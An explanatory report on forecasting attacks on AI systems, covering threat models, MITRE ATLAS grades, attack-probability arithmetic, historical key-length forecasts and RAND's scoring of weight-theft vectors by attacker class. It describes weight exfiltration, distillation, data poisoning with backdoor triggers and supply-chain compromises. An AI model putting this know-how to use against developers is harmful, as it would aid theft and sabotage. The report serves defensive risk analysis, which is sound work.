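# Forecasting attacks on AI systems from what adversaries can do and spend

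## What it means to forecast attacks on AI systems

Forecasting attacks on AI systems means estimating whether someone will attack them, who, when, and how likely the attack is to succeed. Forecasters rarely have a long record of past attacks to extrapolate from, so they reason from what attackers know how to do, how much money and time they have, and what they stand to gain. They borrow descriptions of attackers from computer security and methods of calculation from risk analysis. Because evidence is often thin, they also use structured methods for getting people to express their judgments as numbers.

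This report covers attacks *on* AI. *OllamaDrama* (2026), which used decoy servers to measure attacks on exposed language models, separates these from attacks *with* AI, such as using a model to write malware against a bank. One operation can involve both, as when a thief uses AI to break into an AI company, but the two types require different estimates.

### What attackers can go after

An AI system is an ordinary computer system with a trained model inside it. The model's abilities are stored in its weights, the numbers it learns in training. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough hardware can run the model. *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* (Smith and Ingram, 2025) divides the targets into models, data, software, the run-time environment and hardware. Attackers can also target the public interface, through which customers send queries, and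 the developer's staff, whom they can trick, bribe or recruit. Access to one target can give an attacker access to another. In the general architecture described in *Securing AI Systems* (Kiribuchi, Zenitani and Semitsu, 2025), developers keep fine-tuning a model on data from its daily use, so an attacker who can only type into the public interface may still be able to get text into the training data.

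Model theft means acquiring a private model, or its abilities, without the owner's consent. A thief can break into the owner's systems and move the weights out, which is called exfiltration. A thief can also, without breaking in, send the model many queries and train a new model on the answers. This training, called distillation, produces a model with similar abilities rather than a copy of the weights.

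Data poisoning means planting material in training data to change how the model behaves. Some poisoning just makes the model perform worse. A more targeted version installs a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that appears only when a chosen trigger is present. In one experiment that Smith and Ingram describe, a vision model classified a stop sign as a speed-limit sign when the sign had a yellow square on it.

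A supply-chain compromise attacks a target through software, hardware, data or services that it gets from others. In late 2022, attackers uploaded a malicious package called torchtriton to the main public index of Python software. PyTorch, a widely used framework for building models, had a component with the same name in its own index, and under certain settings the standard installer installed the public one instead. Smith and Ingram report that the malicious package then collected usernames, environment variables and files from users' home directories and sent them out.

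The three families overlap. A poisoned dataset that a developer downloads is also a supply-chain compromise, and a malicious package may be only the first step in a theft of weights. Anyone who counts incidents has to decide how to label such cases, and two people who label them differently will get different counts.

### Threat models

Security teams usually begin with a threat model, which states who might attack a system, what they want, what they can do and by which routes. At a company that sells access to a language model, the security team lists the assets worth stealing or damaging, which are the weights, the training data and the service itself. It then lists adversaries and their aims, perhaps a rival who wants the model's abilities cheaply and a state that wants the weights. Next, it lists what each adversary can already reach. *Multi-Agent Framework for Threat Mitigation and Resilience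 in AI-Based Systems* (2025), for instance, matches four types of adversary with the assets open to each.

From there the team traces attack vectors, the routes or techniques by which an attacker makes progress. For example, an attacker might read the company's papers and blog posts to learn which open-source packages it uses, publish a malicious version of one, and wait for an engineer to install it. The package collects the engineer's credentials, and the attacker uses them to log in and copy the weights out slowly enough to escape notice. At each stage the team asks which defence stands in the way and how likely the attacker is to get past it, then ranks the routes by how urgently they need closing.

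Forecasters can take the stages of an attack from ATLAS, a public catalogue that MITRE (2023), an American non-profit research organisation, compiles from real attacks and from realistic demonstrations by security teams. ATLAS sorts attackers' behaviour into tactics, which are the aims of each stage (such as gaining initial access), and techniques, which are the ways of achieving those aims. The July 2026 edition (MITRE, 2026) has sixteen tactics, running from reconnaissance to impact. However, Kiribuchi and colleagues list several attacks from the research literature that they could not match to any entry, and the *Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report* (2025) objects that ATLAS relies on documented attacks rather than forward-looking scenarios. That policy is sensible for a catalogue, but a forecaster also has to consider attacks that nobody has yet recorded.

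In writing about AI risk, "threat model" has another meaning. *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* (Halstead and Righetti, 2026) uses it for a step-by-step account of how an ability leads to damage, with an estimate of how large or likely the damage is, and notes that cybersecurity specialists use the term differently. A security team's threat model of a computer worm would describe who might release it and how it gets into a given network, while the paper's threat model starts with an AI system's ability to help write a certain kind of malicious code and ends with an expected annual loss in dollars. The paper treats "risk model" as a near-synonym, and that term is less confusing.

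### Feasibility and forecast

A security threat model describes which attacks are feasible, meaning that an attacker of a given kind could succeed if it tried. A forecast also needs an estimate of how often attackers will try. Feasibility and frequency can be far apart, as ATLAS shows. In 2025 MITRE began to grade each ATLAS technique by the evidence behind it. Under the definitions in MITRE's *Updates* (2025), a technique is "Feasible" if it has worked in a research setting, "Demonstrated" if it has worked in a realistic exercise, and "Realized" if a hostile actor has used it in a real incident.

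| Technique in ATLAS, July 2026 | Family | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| Exfiltration via cyber means | Theft | Realized |
| Extracting a model through its interface | Theft | Realized |
| Training data poisoning | Poisoning | Realized |
| Compromise of AI software | Supply chain | Realized |
| Compromise of a container registry (a store of packaged software) | Supply chain | Demonstrated |
| Compromise of hardware | Supply chain | Feasible |

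MITRE grades a technique "Realized" after a single incident, and a thousand incidents would not raise the grade, so even "Realized" doesn't show how often attacks happen. Exfiltration has this grade, but that doesn't mean anyone has stolen a leading model, because the entry covers any AI material or other information an intruder might want. MITRE grades full access to a model's architecture and parameters only as "Demonstrated".

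Some feasible attacks also stay rare because easier ones achieve the same result. Smith and Ingram observe that most academic attacks on models depend on mathematical optimisation, but an intruder who already has access to the system can often reach the same goal by ordinary hacking.

### From attempts to probabilities

The basic identity is simple:

expected incidents = number of attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success per attempt

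Suppose fifty groups each make two attempts a year on AI developers, and each attempt has a 2% chance of success. The expected number of successes is 50 × 2 × 0.02, or two a year. To estimate risk, FAIR (Factor Analysis of Information Risk), a standard method that Huwyler (2025) describes in *Standardized Threat Taxonomy for AI Security, Governance, and Regulatory Compliance*, combines the frequency of loss events such as these with the probable size of each loss.

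Often people want to know whether an attack will succeed at all. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, it fails with probability 1 − p. If the attempts are independent, all n of them fail with probability (1 − p)^n, so the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − p)^n

If each attempt independently has a p = 2% chance of success and attackers make n = 100 attempts, the chance that every attempt fails is 0.98^100, or about 13%, so the chance of at least one success is about 87%. That chance passes 50% at the 35th attempt. A defence that stops 98% of attacks is therefore inadequate against a group of attackers who are persistent enough.

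The answer depends heavily on p, which is usually the hardest number to know. At p = 0.2%, the 87% falls to 18%. An attack has stages, so p is itself the product of the chances of passing each stage, given success at the one before. With four stages and a 40% chance at each, p is about 2.6%. With a 50% chance at each, it is 6.25%. The value of p also depends on what counts as an attempt. A forecaster can treat ten thousand deceptive emails as ten thousand attempts with a tiny p or as one campaign with a larger p, as long as p and n use the same definition of an attempt.

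Attackers differ, so a more careful version gives each class of attacker its own probability. For each class i, Halstead and Righetti estimate the chance that its members are able to attack and the chance that at least one is willing, then multiply the two to get p_i. They combine the classes as 1 − ∏(1 − p_i), where ∏ means "multiply these terms together", because adding the probabilities would double-count the years in which two classes attack. Their model has no separate term for the number of attackers, and they write that in retrospect one might have been preferable.

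Real attempts are not independent, however, because many targets share defences. MITRE notes that many AI systems rely on the same underlying models and therefore have the same vulnerabilities. Suppose a common defence is equally likely to have a flaw or not, and nobody knows which. Each attempt has a 4% chance of success if the flaw exists and no chance otherwise. The average chance per attempt is still 2%, and the expected number of incidents in a hundred attempts is still two. But the chance of at least one incident is now about 49%, because half the time no attempt can succeed. If the flaw does exist, the expected number of incidents is four. This correlation matters to anyone who insures several AI developers at once.

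Attackers also learn, which raises p over successive attempts. They can test an attack on an offline copy of a model, where the victim can't see it, and then use it against many devices that run the same model. Defenders lower p when they repair what the last intruder exploited. Halstead and Righetti limited their model to the first major attack of a year because that attack might serve as a warning that improves security or might inspire copycats, and they judged such effects too difficult to model.

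### What investment buys

Money affects every factor of the identity. A budget ten times larger pays for ten times as many attempts if the price per attempt stays the same. Better people and ready-made tools raise p, and so does patience. A team that can wait two years for an engineer's mistake has better odds than one that must show results in a week, even if each makes a single attempt. Attackers can also buy access. MITRE describes commercial services that resell the use of AI models and spread the traffic over many accounts, which makes large-scale copying through the public interface hard to detect.

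Gaining access and taking time to prepare can cost an attacker far more than writing code. The United States and Israel used the Stuxnet worm to damage centrifuges at an Iranian nuclear site. The malware cost millions to tens of millions of dollars, by Halstead and Righetti's account. The whole operation, including human spies and tests on mock centrifuges, cost $1 billion to $2 billion, according to the CIA's director at the time. Few organisations can spend that much. Halstead and Righetti adapt five classes of attacker from RAND, an American research institute. Across these classes, the budget per operation rises from $1,000 to $1 billion, while the estimated number of attackers falls from about a million to about five.

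Cost also affects who attacks. An attacker who cares only about money will try when the chance of success times the prize exceeds the cost of trying. A 2% chance at a $10 million prize makes an attempt worth $200,000, so no such attacker will try if it costs $300,000. If a new tool cuts the cost to $100,000, the number of attackers can jump from none to many without any change in motives. A defence that relies on an infeasibility assumption, the belief that an attack costs too much or is too hard for anyone to carry out, can therefore fail even if the defence itself hasn't changed. The calculation is more complicated for states, because a government may pay far more for a model than anyone could earn by selling it.

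### Why past counts are not enough

The natural way to estimate the factors is from the base rate, meaning how often similar events have happened before, but the records for AI are poor. Huwyler sorted 133 incidents logged between May and November 2025 in the AI Incident Database, a public register. Misuse of AI accounted for 81, unreliable output for 36 and supply-chain attacks for seven, leaving nine for six other categories, including poisoning and model theft. These low counts don't show that poisoning and theft are rare, because a public register holds only incidents that become public. Huwyler makes this point about bias and gradual loss of accuracy, which companies tend to keep to themselves. It applies even more to a poisoned model whose owner hasn't noticed anything wrong.

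Other counts can overstate the growth in attacks. Cunningham and Dotter (2026), in *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry*, report that a project with outside companies produced more than 45 new techniques and sub-techniques and more than 20 new case studies. A catalogue grows when more people submit cases, even if attackers do nothing new.

Even a complete record of past attacks would go out of date, because attackers and defenders both adapt. Between 1998 and 2005, individual hackers regularly released worms that infected thousands to tens of millions of machines. Then security improved, and states carried out the recent major attacks. A forecast extrapolated from the first period would have greatly overestimated the number of later worms by lone hackers. Extrapolating from the quieter years since then assumes that such attacks will stay as hard as they are now,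 which Halstead and Righetti doubt. For a new kind of attack, the record contains no successes, which is weaker evidence of low risk than it looks. Five years without a success are compatible, at the 95% confidence level, with a yearly chance as high as 45%.

So forecasters rely on judgment and use structured methods to make it more reliable. One is expert elicitation, a procedure for obtaining numerical estimates from experts. In the Delphi method, experts answer in rounds. Between rounds they see each other's anonymous estimates and reasons and may revise their own, so they can judge an argument without knowing its author's rank. Some studies add superforecasters, generalists with a proven record of accurate probability forecasts. One test of such a record is calibration. When a well-calibrated forecaster gives events a 20% chance, about one in five of them happens. Halstead and Righetti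 cite many studies in which a group's pooled estimate was more accurate than those of individuals. But pooling cannot remove an error that everyone shares. In Halstead and Righetti's own survey, the median expert and the median superforecaster both gave dates for a milestone in AI hacking ability that now look too late. Calibration is also hard to check for the attacks that matter most, because they are rare and a forecast can't be scored if the victim keeps the attack secret.

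## Encryption key lengths set from attackers' budgets

Cryptographers were estimating the dollar cost of attacks by 1977, and enough time has passed to check their forecasts against events. They ask only how long an encryption key must be to resist an attacker with a given budget.

A key of b bits has 2^b possible values. If the cipher has no flaw, the attacker can only try keys until one works, a method called brute force. On average, this takes half the possible keys, or 2^(b−1) trials. Each extra bit doubles that number. A forecaster can then price an attack by dividing the number of trials by the number that a dollar buys.

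### A price for each kind of attacker

Blaze, Diffie and colleagues (1996) did this calculation in *Minimal Key Lengths for Symmetric Ciphers to Provide Adequate Commercial Security*, for attackers ranging from a lone hacker to an intelligence agency. They began with the hardware on sale. A $200 programmable chip (FPGA) could test 30 million keys a second, a thousand times as many as a personal computer. A $10 custom chip (ASIC) could test 200 million, but was available only to organisations that could pay for its design and order it in quantity.

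An attacker with a single FPGA, which cost about $400 mounted on a card, could try 30 million keys a second. The Data Encryption Standard (DES), the US government's cipher since 1977, uses a 56-bit key. Finding one takes 2^55 trials on average, or 38 years at that speed. Attackers can split the search among any number of chips, so 25 cards costing $10,000 would take 556 days. If a card runs constantly for three years before it wears out, the cost per key is about $5,000 in both cases.

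| Attacker | Budget | Tool | Time (cost) per 40-bit key | Time (cost) per 56-bit key | Bits needed in late 1995 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lone hacker | Tiny | Scavenged computer time | 1 week | Infeasible | 45 |
| Lone hacker | $400 | FPGA | 5 hours ($0.08) | 38 years ($5,000) | 50 |
| Small business | $10,000 | FPGA | 12 minutes ($0.08) | 556 days ($5,000) | 55 |
| Corporate department | $300,000 | FPGA | 24 seconds ($0.08) | 19 days ($5,000) | 60 |
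| | | ASIC | 0.18 seconds ($0.001) | 3 hours ($38) | |
| Big company | $10 million | FPGA | 0.7 seconds ($0.08) | 13 hours ($5,000) | 70 |
| | | ASIC | 0.005 seconds ($0.001) | 6 minutes ($38) | |
| Intelligence agency | $300 million | ASIC | 0.0002 seconds ($0.001) | 12 seconds ($38) | 75 |

The last column follows from the others. A 75-bit key takes 2^19 times as much work as a 56-bit key, so the agency's 12 seconds become about 70 days and its $38 becomes about $20 million, which few secrets are worth. Blaze and colleagues added 14 bits to keep data safe for 20 years, assuming that computing power per dollar doubles every 18 months (a version of Moore's law). They recommended at least 90 bits. RAND's five classes of attacker cover a similar range.

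### The machine that broke DES

The first public test of these prices came in July 1998. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American civil liberties group, built a key-search machine for less than $250,000 and entered it in a contest to decrypt a DES message. The machine had over 37,000 search units and tested 92 billion keys a second, according to the website of the chip company Rambus. It found the key after 56 hours, which was partly luck, because it had covered only about a quarter of the keys. Searching all 2^56 keys at that speed takes about nine days, so the average search takes four and a half.

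Blaze and colleagues had estimated that an attacker with $300,000 and custom chips would take an average of 3 hours to break a DES key. EFF also used custom chips and had the benefit of two and a half more years of progress, but its average was about 36 times as long. Part of the reason is that the table uses the same price per custom chip for every buyer, although a small buyer has to spread the design cost over few chips. Research and design took most of EFF's budget. Still, the paper was right about what mattered to DES users, which was that an organisation of modest means could break the cipher. John Gilmore, who led the project, said in a 1998 announcement by the publisher O'Reilly that if a civil liberties group could build such a machine, practically anyone could.

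The table overstated security against attackers with the smallest budgets. It lists breaking a 56-bit key as infeasible for a hacker who scavenges idle computer time, which was true of a hacker working alone. But in 1997 volunteers pooled their computers over the Internet and found a DES key in about four months. In January 1999 a worldwide team combined EFF's machine with volunteers' computers and found one in less than 23 hours, as EFF (1999) announced. A list of attackers' budgets doesn't account for attackers who can borrow hardware from others.

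### A formula for any year

In 2001 Lenstra and Verheul, in *Selecting Cryptographic Key Sizes*, published a formula that gives a key length for any year. It starts from a judgment about the past, that DES was secure enough for commercial use until 1982. After that, attackers gain from cheaper computing and from growing budgets. The work of breaking a key has to grow as fast as attackers' capacity, and since each extra bit doubles the work, the defender needs one more bit for each doubling of capacity:

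key length in year y = 56 + (y − s)(12/m + t/b) − log₂ v

Here s is the last year in which the user trusted DES, 1982 by default. Computing power doubles every m months (18 by default), and attackers' budgets double every b years (10 by default, roughly as often as US national product had been doubling). The switch t is 1 if m describes computing power per dollar (the default) and 0 if m describes computing power regardless of price. The last term corrects for a cipher that runs v times slower than DES and disappears when v is 1.

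For 2026, the formula gives

56 + 44 × (12/18 + 1/10) = 56 + 33.7 = 89.7

which rounds up to 90 bits, the figure in Lenstra and Verheul's own table. Cheaper computing accounts for 29.3 of the added bits and larger budgets for only 4.4. The table also puts a minimum price on the hardware for a one-day attack on a key of the recommended length: about $40 million in 1982 and $841 million in 2026.

Changing the assumptions changes the answer only modestly. If computing power doubles every 24 months instead of 18, the 2026 figure falls to 83 bits. If it doubles every 18 months but the user trusted DES until 1995, the figure falls to 80. If an attacker has a hundred times the expected budget, the defender needs seven more bits. Those bits add almost no work, since Blaze and colleagues found that encrypting with a 128-bit key takes little more computing than with a 40-bit one. The Advanced Encryption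 Standard, which replaced DES, has keys of at least 128 bits, a length the formula doesn't require until about 2076. Giry and Bulens (2020), in *Cryptographic Key Length Recommendation*, offer an online calculator for trying other settings.

Lenstra and Verheul checked their doubling time against designs for DES-breaking machines. A 1980 design would have cost $50 million and taken two days, so a $1 million version would have taken 100 days. Thirteen years of doublings cut that to about six hours, close to the 3.5 hours that a detailed $1 million design published by Michael Wiener in 1993 would have taken. Extended to 1998, the same trend gives 4.6 hours for a machine costing $130,000, their price for EFF's machine. They put the real figure at 112 hours, 24 times as long, and relay the explanation that, for a machine this small, doubling the budget would have quadrupled the performance. The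 error was on the safe side, since the trend overestimated the attacker's speed, and it amounts to less than five bits of key length, or about six years of the formula's growth.

Publicly known machines show only the minimum that attackers can do. Lenstra and Verheul report that after Wiener presented his design at a conference, someone complimented him on it and offered to sell him a similar machine, already five years old, for 15% less.

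### The falling price of a SHA-1 collision

SHA-1 provides a second test, because one forecaster estimated what an attack on it would cost in particular years. SHA-1 is a hash function, which turns a message of any length into a 160-bit fingerprint. Digital signatures often cover the fingerprint rather than the message. Two messages with the same fingerprint are called a collision, and an attacker who can make one may be able to get a signature on a harmless document and attach it to a harmful one. Finding a collision by brute force takes about 2^80 operations, and on that basis Lenstra and Verheul judged SHA-1's length adequate until 2013.

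In 2005, Xiaoyun Wang, Yiqun Lisa Yin and Hongbo Yu found a method for producing SHA-1 collisions in only 2^69 operations. The cryptographer Bruce Schneier reported the finding in *SHA-1 Broken*, calling it a major result that all but ruled out SHA-1 for digital signatures. By Lenstra and Verheul's rule of thumb, 2^69 operations correspond to a 69-bit key, which their table lists as adequate only until 1998, fifteen years earlier than SHA-1's expiry date before the attack.

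The timing of further improvements was hard to predict. Researchers soon reduced the number of operations needed to find a SHA-1 collision to 2^63, and a later claimed attack needed 2^52. Schneier wrote in *Ever Better Cryptanalytic Results Against SHA-1* that if the analysis was correct, an actual collision should follow within the year. None appeared in that time, and by 2012 forecasters were basing their estimates on an attack that needed 2^60 operations.

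Jesse Walker of Intel made the 2012 forecast, which Schneier published in *When Will We See Collisions for SHA-1?* Walker estimated that the attack's 2^60 operations would take 2^74 processor cycles. A commodity server supplied about 2^61 cycles a year, so the attack needed 2^13, or 8,192, server-years. At Amazon's rental price of about $350 per server-year, that came to $2.77 million. Walker assumed that rental prices would stay the same while servers doubled in speed every 18 months. He concluded that organised crime could afford a collision by 2018 and a university project could by 2021.

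| Year | Walker's 2012 projection | Later estimates of the cost |
|---|---|---|
| 2012 | $2.77 million | |
| 2015 | $700,000 | $75,000 to $120,000 |
| 2018 | $173,000 | |
| 2020 | about $69,000 (interpolated) | $11,000 |
| 2021 | $43,000 | |

The 2015 estimate assumed 49 to 78 days on a cluster of 512 graphics processors, according to Threatpost's *Practical SHA-1 Collision Months, Not Years, Away*. Researchers at Google and the Dutch institute CWI produced the first real collision in 2017, a year before Walker projected that organised crime could afford one. In 2020 Gaëtan Leurent and Thomas Peyrin put the cost of a collision at $11,000, according to Vumetric's *Hash snag* (2020). For $45,000 they could make a more dangerous kind, in which the attacker chooses how each of the two messages begins.

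Walker's prices were thus six to nine times too high in 2015 and about six times too high in 2020, so his trend line ran roughly four years behind actual prices. He had warned that his estimates could be too high, because his calculation left out graphics processors, custom hardware and better attacks, all of which could only lower the cost. Schneier told Threatpost that the old estimate had allowed for Moore's law but not for improvements to the attack, which are "not predictable".

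### What a trend line misses

Lenstra and Verheul tried to forecast mathematical progress where it had been steady. The security of RSA, a widely used public-key system, depends on the difficulty of factoring large numbers. They listed fifteen improvements in factoring and related methods since the early 1970s and estimated that these had helped attackers about as much as faster hardware had. So for RSA they assumed that better methods would halve the work of factoring every 18 months, on top of the gains from Moore's law. This assumption is reasonable when progress consists of many modest steps, but it would have failed for the knapsack ciphers, a once popular family that a new type of attack broke in the 1980s. Lenstra and Verheul warned that "a single bright idea" could do the same to any system in use.

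An AI model has produced an idea of this kind. A large quantum computer could break RSA, so the US standards agency, NIST, has adopted replacements that should withstand one. Two of them, ML-KEM for exchanging keys and ML-DSA for signatures, depend on problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions. To save space and time, both use lattices with extra algebraic structure. On 30 November 2026 Anthropic published a quantum algorithm, found by one of its Claude models, that exploits this structure.

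Cryptographers had expected the work needed for an attack to rise roughly exponentially with n, the size of each structured block, but the new algorithm's running time is quasi-polynomial, about n^(log n) when the number of blocks stays fixed. Leaving out constants, doubling n from 256 to 512 raises 2^n from 2^256 to 2^512, but raises n^(log₂ n) only from 2^64 to 2^81.

These figures illustrate growth rates and are nowhere near the cost of a real attack. The Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), a panel of cryptographers, estimated in its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) that the algorithm would need far more than 2^1000 quantum operations against the smallest versions of ML-KEM and ML-DSA. The algorithm is much slower than known attacks, which are themselves far from practical. One reason is that both standards keep n at 256 and gain strength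 by adding blocks. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson explained, in an update quoted in Tsai's *Quasi-Polynomial Quantum Algorithms* (2026), that the algorithm's cost rises exponentially with the number of blocks.

The cheapest attack on ML-KEM cost as much on 1 December as on 29 November, but a much cheaper one had become more likely, and the key-length formula has no term for that likelihood. CIRG expects the new attack to improve soon but doesn't know whether the improvements will extend to the standards. Aaronson (2026) similarly notes in *Now It Can Be Told* that the algorithm has huge constants and that researchers often manage to reduce such constants. He had asked in 2022 why NIST didn't accept larger keys in return for lattices with less structure, and never got an answer that fully made sense to him. Anthropic's other results, published the same day as the attack, strengthened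 the case for unstructured lattices.

NIST (2026) said on 3 December that it remained confident in its post-quantum standards, told organisations to adopt them faster and called for new projections. According to the summary in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026), the projections should cover how long today's quantum-vulnerable encryption will remain adequate, and NIST promised a faster timetable for retiring it. NIST had approved its report on the move to the new standards, *Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography Standards* (Moody, Perlner and colleagues, 2026), only six weeks before that statement.

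Other discoveries are still secret. On 2 December, US agencies announced that AI companies had told them of findings that affect some cryptography now in use but do not pose "an immediate and widespread threat" (Matishak and Martin, 2026, *Feds*). Neither the agencies nor the companies have said which systems are affected, so outsiders know that some published cost estimates may be too high, but not which ones.

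Longer keys protect against a steady fall in attackers' costs but may do nothing against the discovery of a better attack. CIRG recommends combining schemes with different mathematical foundations and building systems so that their owners can replace a broken scheme quickly. If two schemes each have an independent 10% chance of being broken within a decade, the chance that both are broken in that time is 1%. Independence is harder to assume when the same AI models are searching for attacks on both.

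### Why it worked for ciphers

The brute-force forecasts came close because the only way to attack a sound cipher is to try keys, and anyone can measure what that costs. Chip speeds and prices were public, researchers published their designs and attacks, and contests showed when a prediction had come true. A thief who wants model weights has many routes, and the cheapest depends on how a particular company is running its systems at the time. There are no public contests to steal a leading developer's weights, and a company that loses them may not disclose it.

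Even for ciphers, the forecasts covered only attacks on the key. In Lenstra and Verheul's experience, nearly all failures came from badly designed protocols or poor passwords. In one common network set-up, users could choose passwords of 14 characters, but the software encrypted each password as two separate halves of seven, so an attacker could guess each half separately. AI developers can encrypt stored weights with keys that no attacker can afford to break, but they have to decrypt the weights to run the model, and a thief can wait until then to steal them.

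AI developers also have no equivalent of adding a bit to a key. No setting on a company's network doubles an attacker's costs for next to nothing, so developers can't cover a 24-fold error in a cost estimate as cheaply as cryptographers could. The attacks on AI that most resemble code-breaking are those researchers can carry out and price themselves, such as copying a model through its public interface or poisoning a training set. But the methods for these attacks are still improving, so their prices are more like those for breaking SHA-1 than those for breaking DES.

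## RAND's estimates of who could steal model weights

RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by Sella Nevo and five colleagues, scores 38 ways of stealing a company's model weights, from bribing an engineer to breaking into an office, for each of five classes of attacker. The team asked experts how likely each method was to work, because nobody can work out the cost of every one. The scores were meant to help companies choose defences, not to forecast thefts, but forecasters have since borrowed the report's attacker classes and its scale of protection.

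The team focused on weights because anyone who steals that one set of files gets the result of all the spending on training. The computing to train GPT-4 reportedly cost $78 million, and Google's Gemini Ultra nearly $200 million, while running such a model cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens (about 750 words). Nevo told Luisa Rodriguez in the interview *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models* that a thief can also run the model where its owner can't monitor it and remove its safeguards with further training.

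### Five classes of attacker

RAND's operational capacity classes, OC1 to OC5, describe operations rather than organisations. A skilled gang's random attacks count as OC2, but a months-long operation by the same gang against one company would be OC3.

| Class | People | Time | Budget | What they start with | Typical attackers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One, with limited expertise | Several days | $1,000 | Nothing | Hobbyists |
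| OC2 | One, broadly capable | Several weeks | $10,000 | Personal hacking infrastructure | Individual professional hackers |
| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals, or an insider | Several months | $1 million | Major attack infrastructure, or an insider's access | Crime syndicates, industrial spies, disgruntled employees |
| OC4 | 100, from several professions | A year | $10 million | Vast infrastructure, legal cover, power to intercept communications | Leading state-sponsored groups, many intelligence agencies |
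| OC5 | 1,000, years ahead of public knowledge | Years | $1 billion | Infrastructure and access built up over decades | The most capable states, for a handful of top priorities |

The budgets are upper limits for a single operation. In an OC4 operation, $10 million pays for a hundred people for a year, or $100,000 each. That leaves little for buying tools, which RAND assumes the state already owns.

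RAND estimates that the leading states can run OC4 operations more than 100 times a year. At the full budget of $10 million each, a hundred would cost $1 billion, which a large state could plausibly spend. The US Department of Defense set aside at least $3.7 billion for cyber operations in 2020, and American spy agencies carried out 231 cyber operations in 2011, though some may have been much smaller than OC4.

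A single scale makes attackers easy to compare, but it groups different kinds of attackers together. OC3 includes both a gang of ten hackers and a senior researcher with a grudge. RAND groups them because defending against either costs about the same, which makes sense for a company planning its security. A forecaster needs to separate them, because the number of potential insiders depends on how many people a company employs and the number of gangs doesn't. Each class is also defined to include everything the classes below it can do, so an OC4 operation is assumed to have an insider's access, although a real state would have to recruit the insider first.

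### From interviews to scores

RAND (2024) interviewed 32 experts. Fourteen worked at leading AI companies, eight of them in senior security jobs. The others were six government specialists in information security, six prominent people from the security industry, four independent AI experts who had worked at leading developers, and two specialists in insider threats.

The team compiled its list of attack vectors mainly from published sources and the experts' suggestions. It included a vector if someone had used it successfully in a real attack on a digital system, if most of the experts who commented on it thought it new but likely to work, or if several experts testified to real uses that had never become public.

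The experts scored the attack vectors, and the team then showed them tentative results and asked for corrections. After that, the experts argued in person at workshops. The procedure resembles a Delphi study without the anonymity, so the experts' rank may have influenced the results.

Most experts commented on only a minority of the vectors, and the team encouraged them to focus on scores they thought were wrong. An expert who skipped a score may have agreed with it or just lacked time. Some answered with ranges or in words, so the team couldn't average the answers and instead chose what it calls a conceptual "center of mass" of opinion. It also threw out opinions that the evidence contradicted, such as a claim that a class of attacker could not do something it had already done several times. RAND doesn't publish how many experts judged each vector or how much they disagreed.

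### What a score means

Each score from 1 to 5 stands for a range of probabilities: up to 20% for a score of 1, then 20–40%, 40–60%, 60–80% and more than 80%. The probability is for one operation against one victim, which RAND assumes is an average technology company with commonly available security. If the vector involves defeating a particular defence, such as tamper-resistant hardware, RAND assumes the victim has that defence.

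RAND counts an attack as successful if it directly helps the attacker steal the weights, even if much work remains. Taking over a random employee's laptop counts only if the attacker can use it to get closer to the weights, so a laptop with no useful permissions doesn't count. The scores are therefore mostly estimates of the chance of completing a step, which is much higher than the chance of a complete theft.

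The probability also reflects whether the attacker would accept the cost and risk of a particular attack if it were necessary to get the weights. But it doesn't reflect whether the attacker wants to steal weights in the first place, because RAND assumes so.

These are ten of the 38 rows:

| Attack vector | OC1 | OC2 | OC3 | OC4 | OC5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tricking employees (social engineering) | 3 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
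| Finding a less secure copy of the data | 2 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 5 |
| Finding and using a single zero-day | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Having a large supply of zero-days | 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 |
| Bribing or persuading an insider | 1 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Getting an agent hired | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| Reaching a network cut off from the internet | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Copying abilities by distillation | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
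| Side-channel attacks | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Military takeover | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

Almost anyone can afford to trick people. RAND describes a $400-a-month service that sends deceptive emails and can get past multifactor authentication. A zero-day, a software flaw the vendor doesn't yet know about, sells for $10,000 to $2.5 million. One of the cheapest would use up an OC2 attacker's whole budget, but an OC3 attacker can afford a good range of them.

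The number of vectors scored 4 or 5 rises with the attacker's resources, from none for OC1 to two for OC2, 13 for OC3, 18 for OC4 and 29 for OC5. The largest proportional jump is between OC2, a lone professional, and OC3, a syndicate or insider, well below the level of states. A company that worries only about foreign intelligence services therefore overlooks attackers who have a good chance of succeeding with a third of the vectors.

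Some attack vectors score 1 for OC1 to OC3 and higher only for states. RAND counts eight of these in its text, but nine rows of its table fit. The nine are getting an agent hired, gaining financial or legal leverage over the company, planting a backdoor in the products that control access, reconstructing weights from a model's answers, side-channel attacks, defeating locks and cameras, breaking into protected hardware, armed break-in and military takeover. A company that plans only for criminals may have no defence against any of them.

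The scores are less precise than they look. In a note to the table, RAND describes the attacker as an arbitrary member of its class, but elsewhere it says the scores represent whichever member is best at the attack in question. Under the second definition, the OC3 column describes a composite attacker who is as good at bribery as the best gang and as well placed as the best insider. Read literally, the score of 2 for military takeover implies that an OC5 operation has at least a 20% chance of getting closer to the weights by seizing a facility. Soldiers entered data centres during Myanmar's 2021 coup, but they did so in their own country.

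RAND describes its lowest score, 1, as "likely infeasible", but that score covers any chance of success from zero to 20%. Two chances that both score 1 can therefore lead to very different numbers of thefts when there are many attackers. Halstead and Righetti count roughly one million attackers in the lowest class. If 10,000 of them each tried once a year, a 0.1% chance per attempt would lead to about ten successes a year, and a 0.001% chance would lead to about one every ten years.

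### Five levels of protection

RAND's security levels, SL1 to SL5, correspond to its classes of attacker, OC1 to OC5. A system at SL3 can likely thwart OC3 operations. For SL5, RAND says only that one could plausibly claim protection against most OC5 operations. RAND assigns a measure that blocks a particular attack vector to the lowest level whose attackers score above 1 on that vector.

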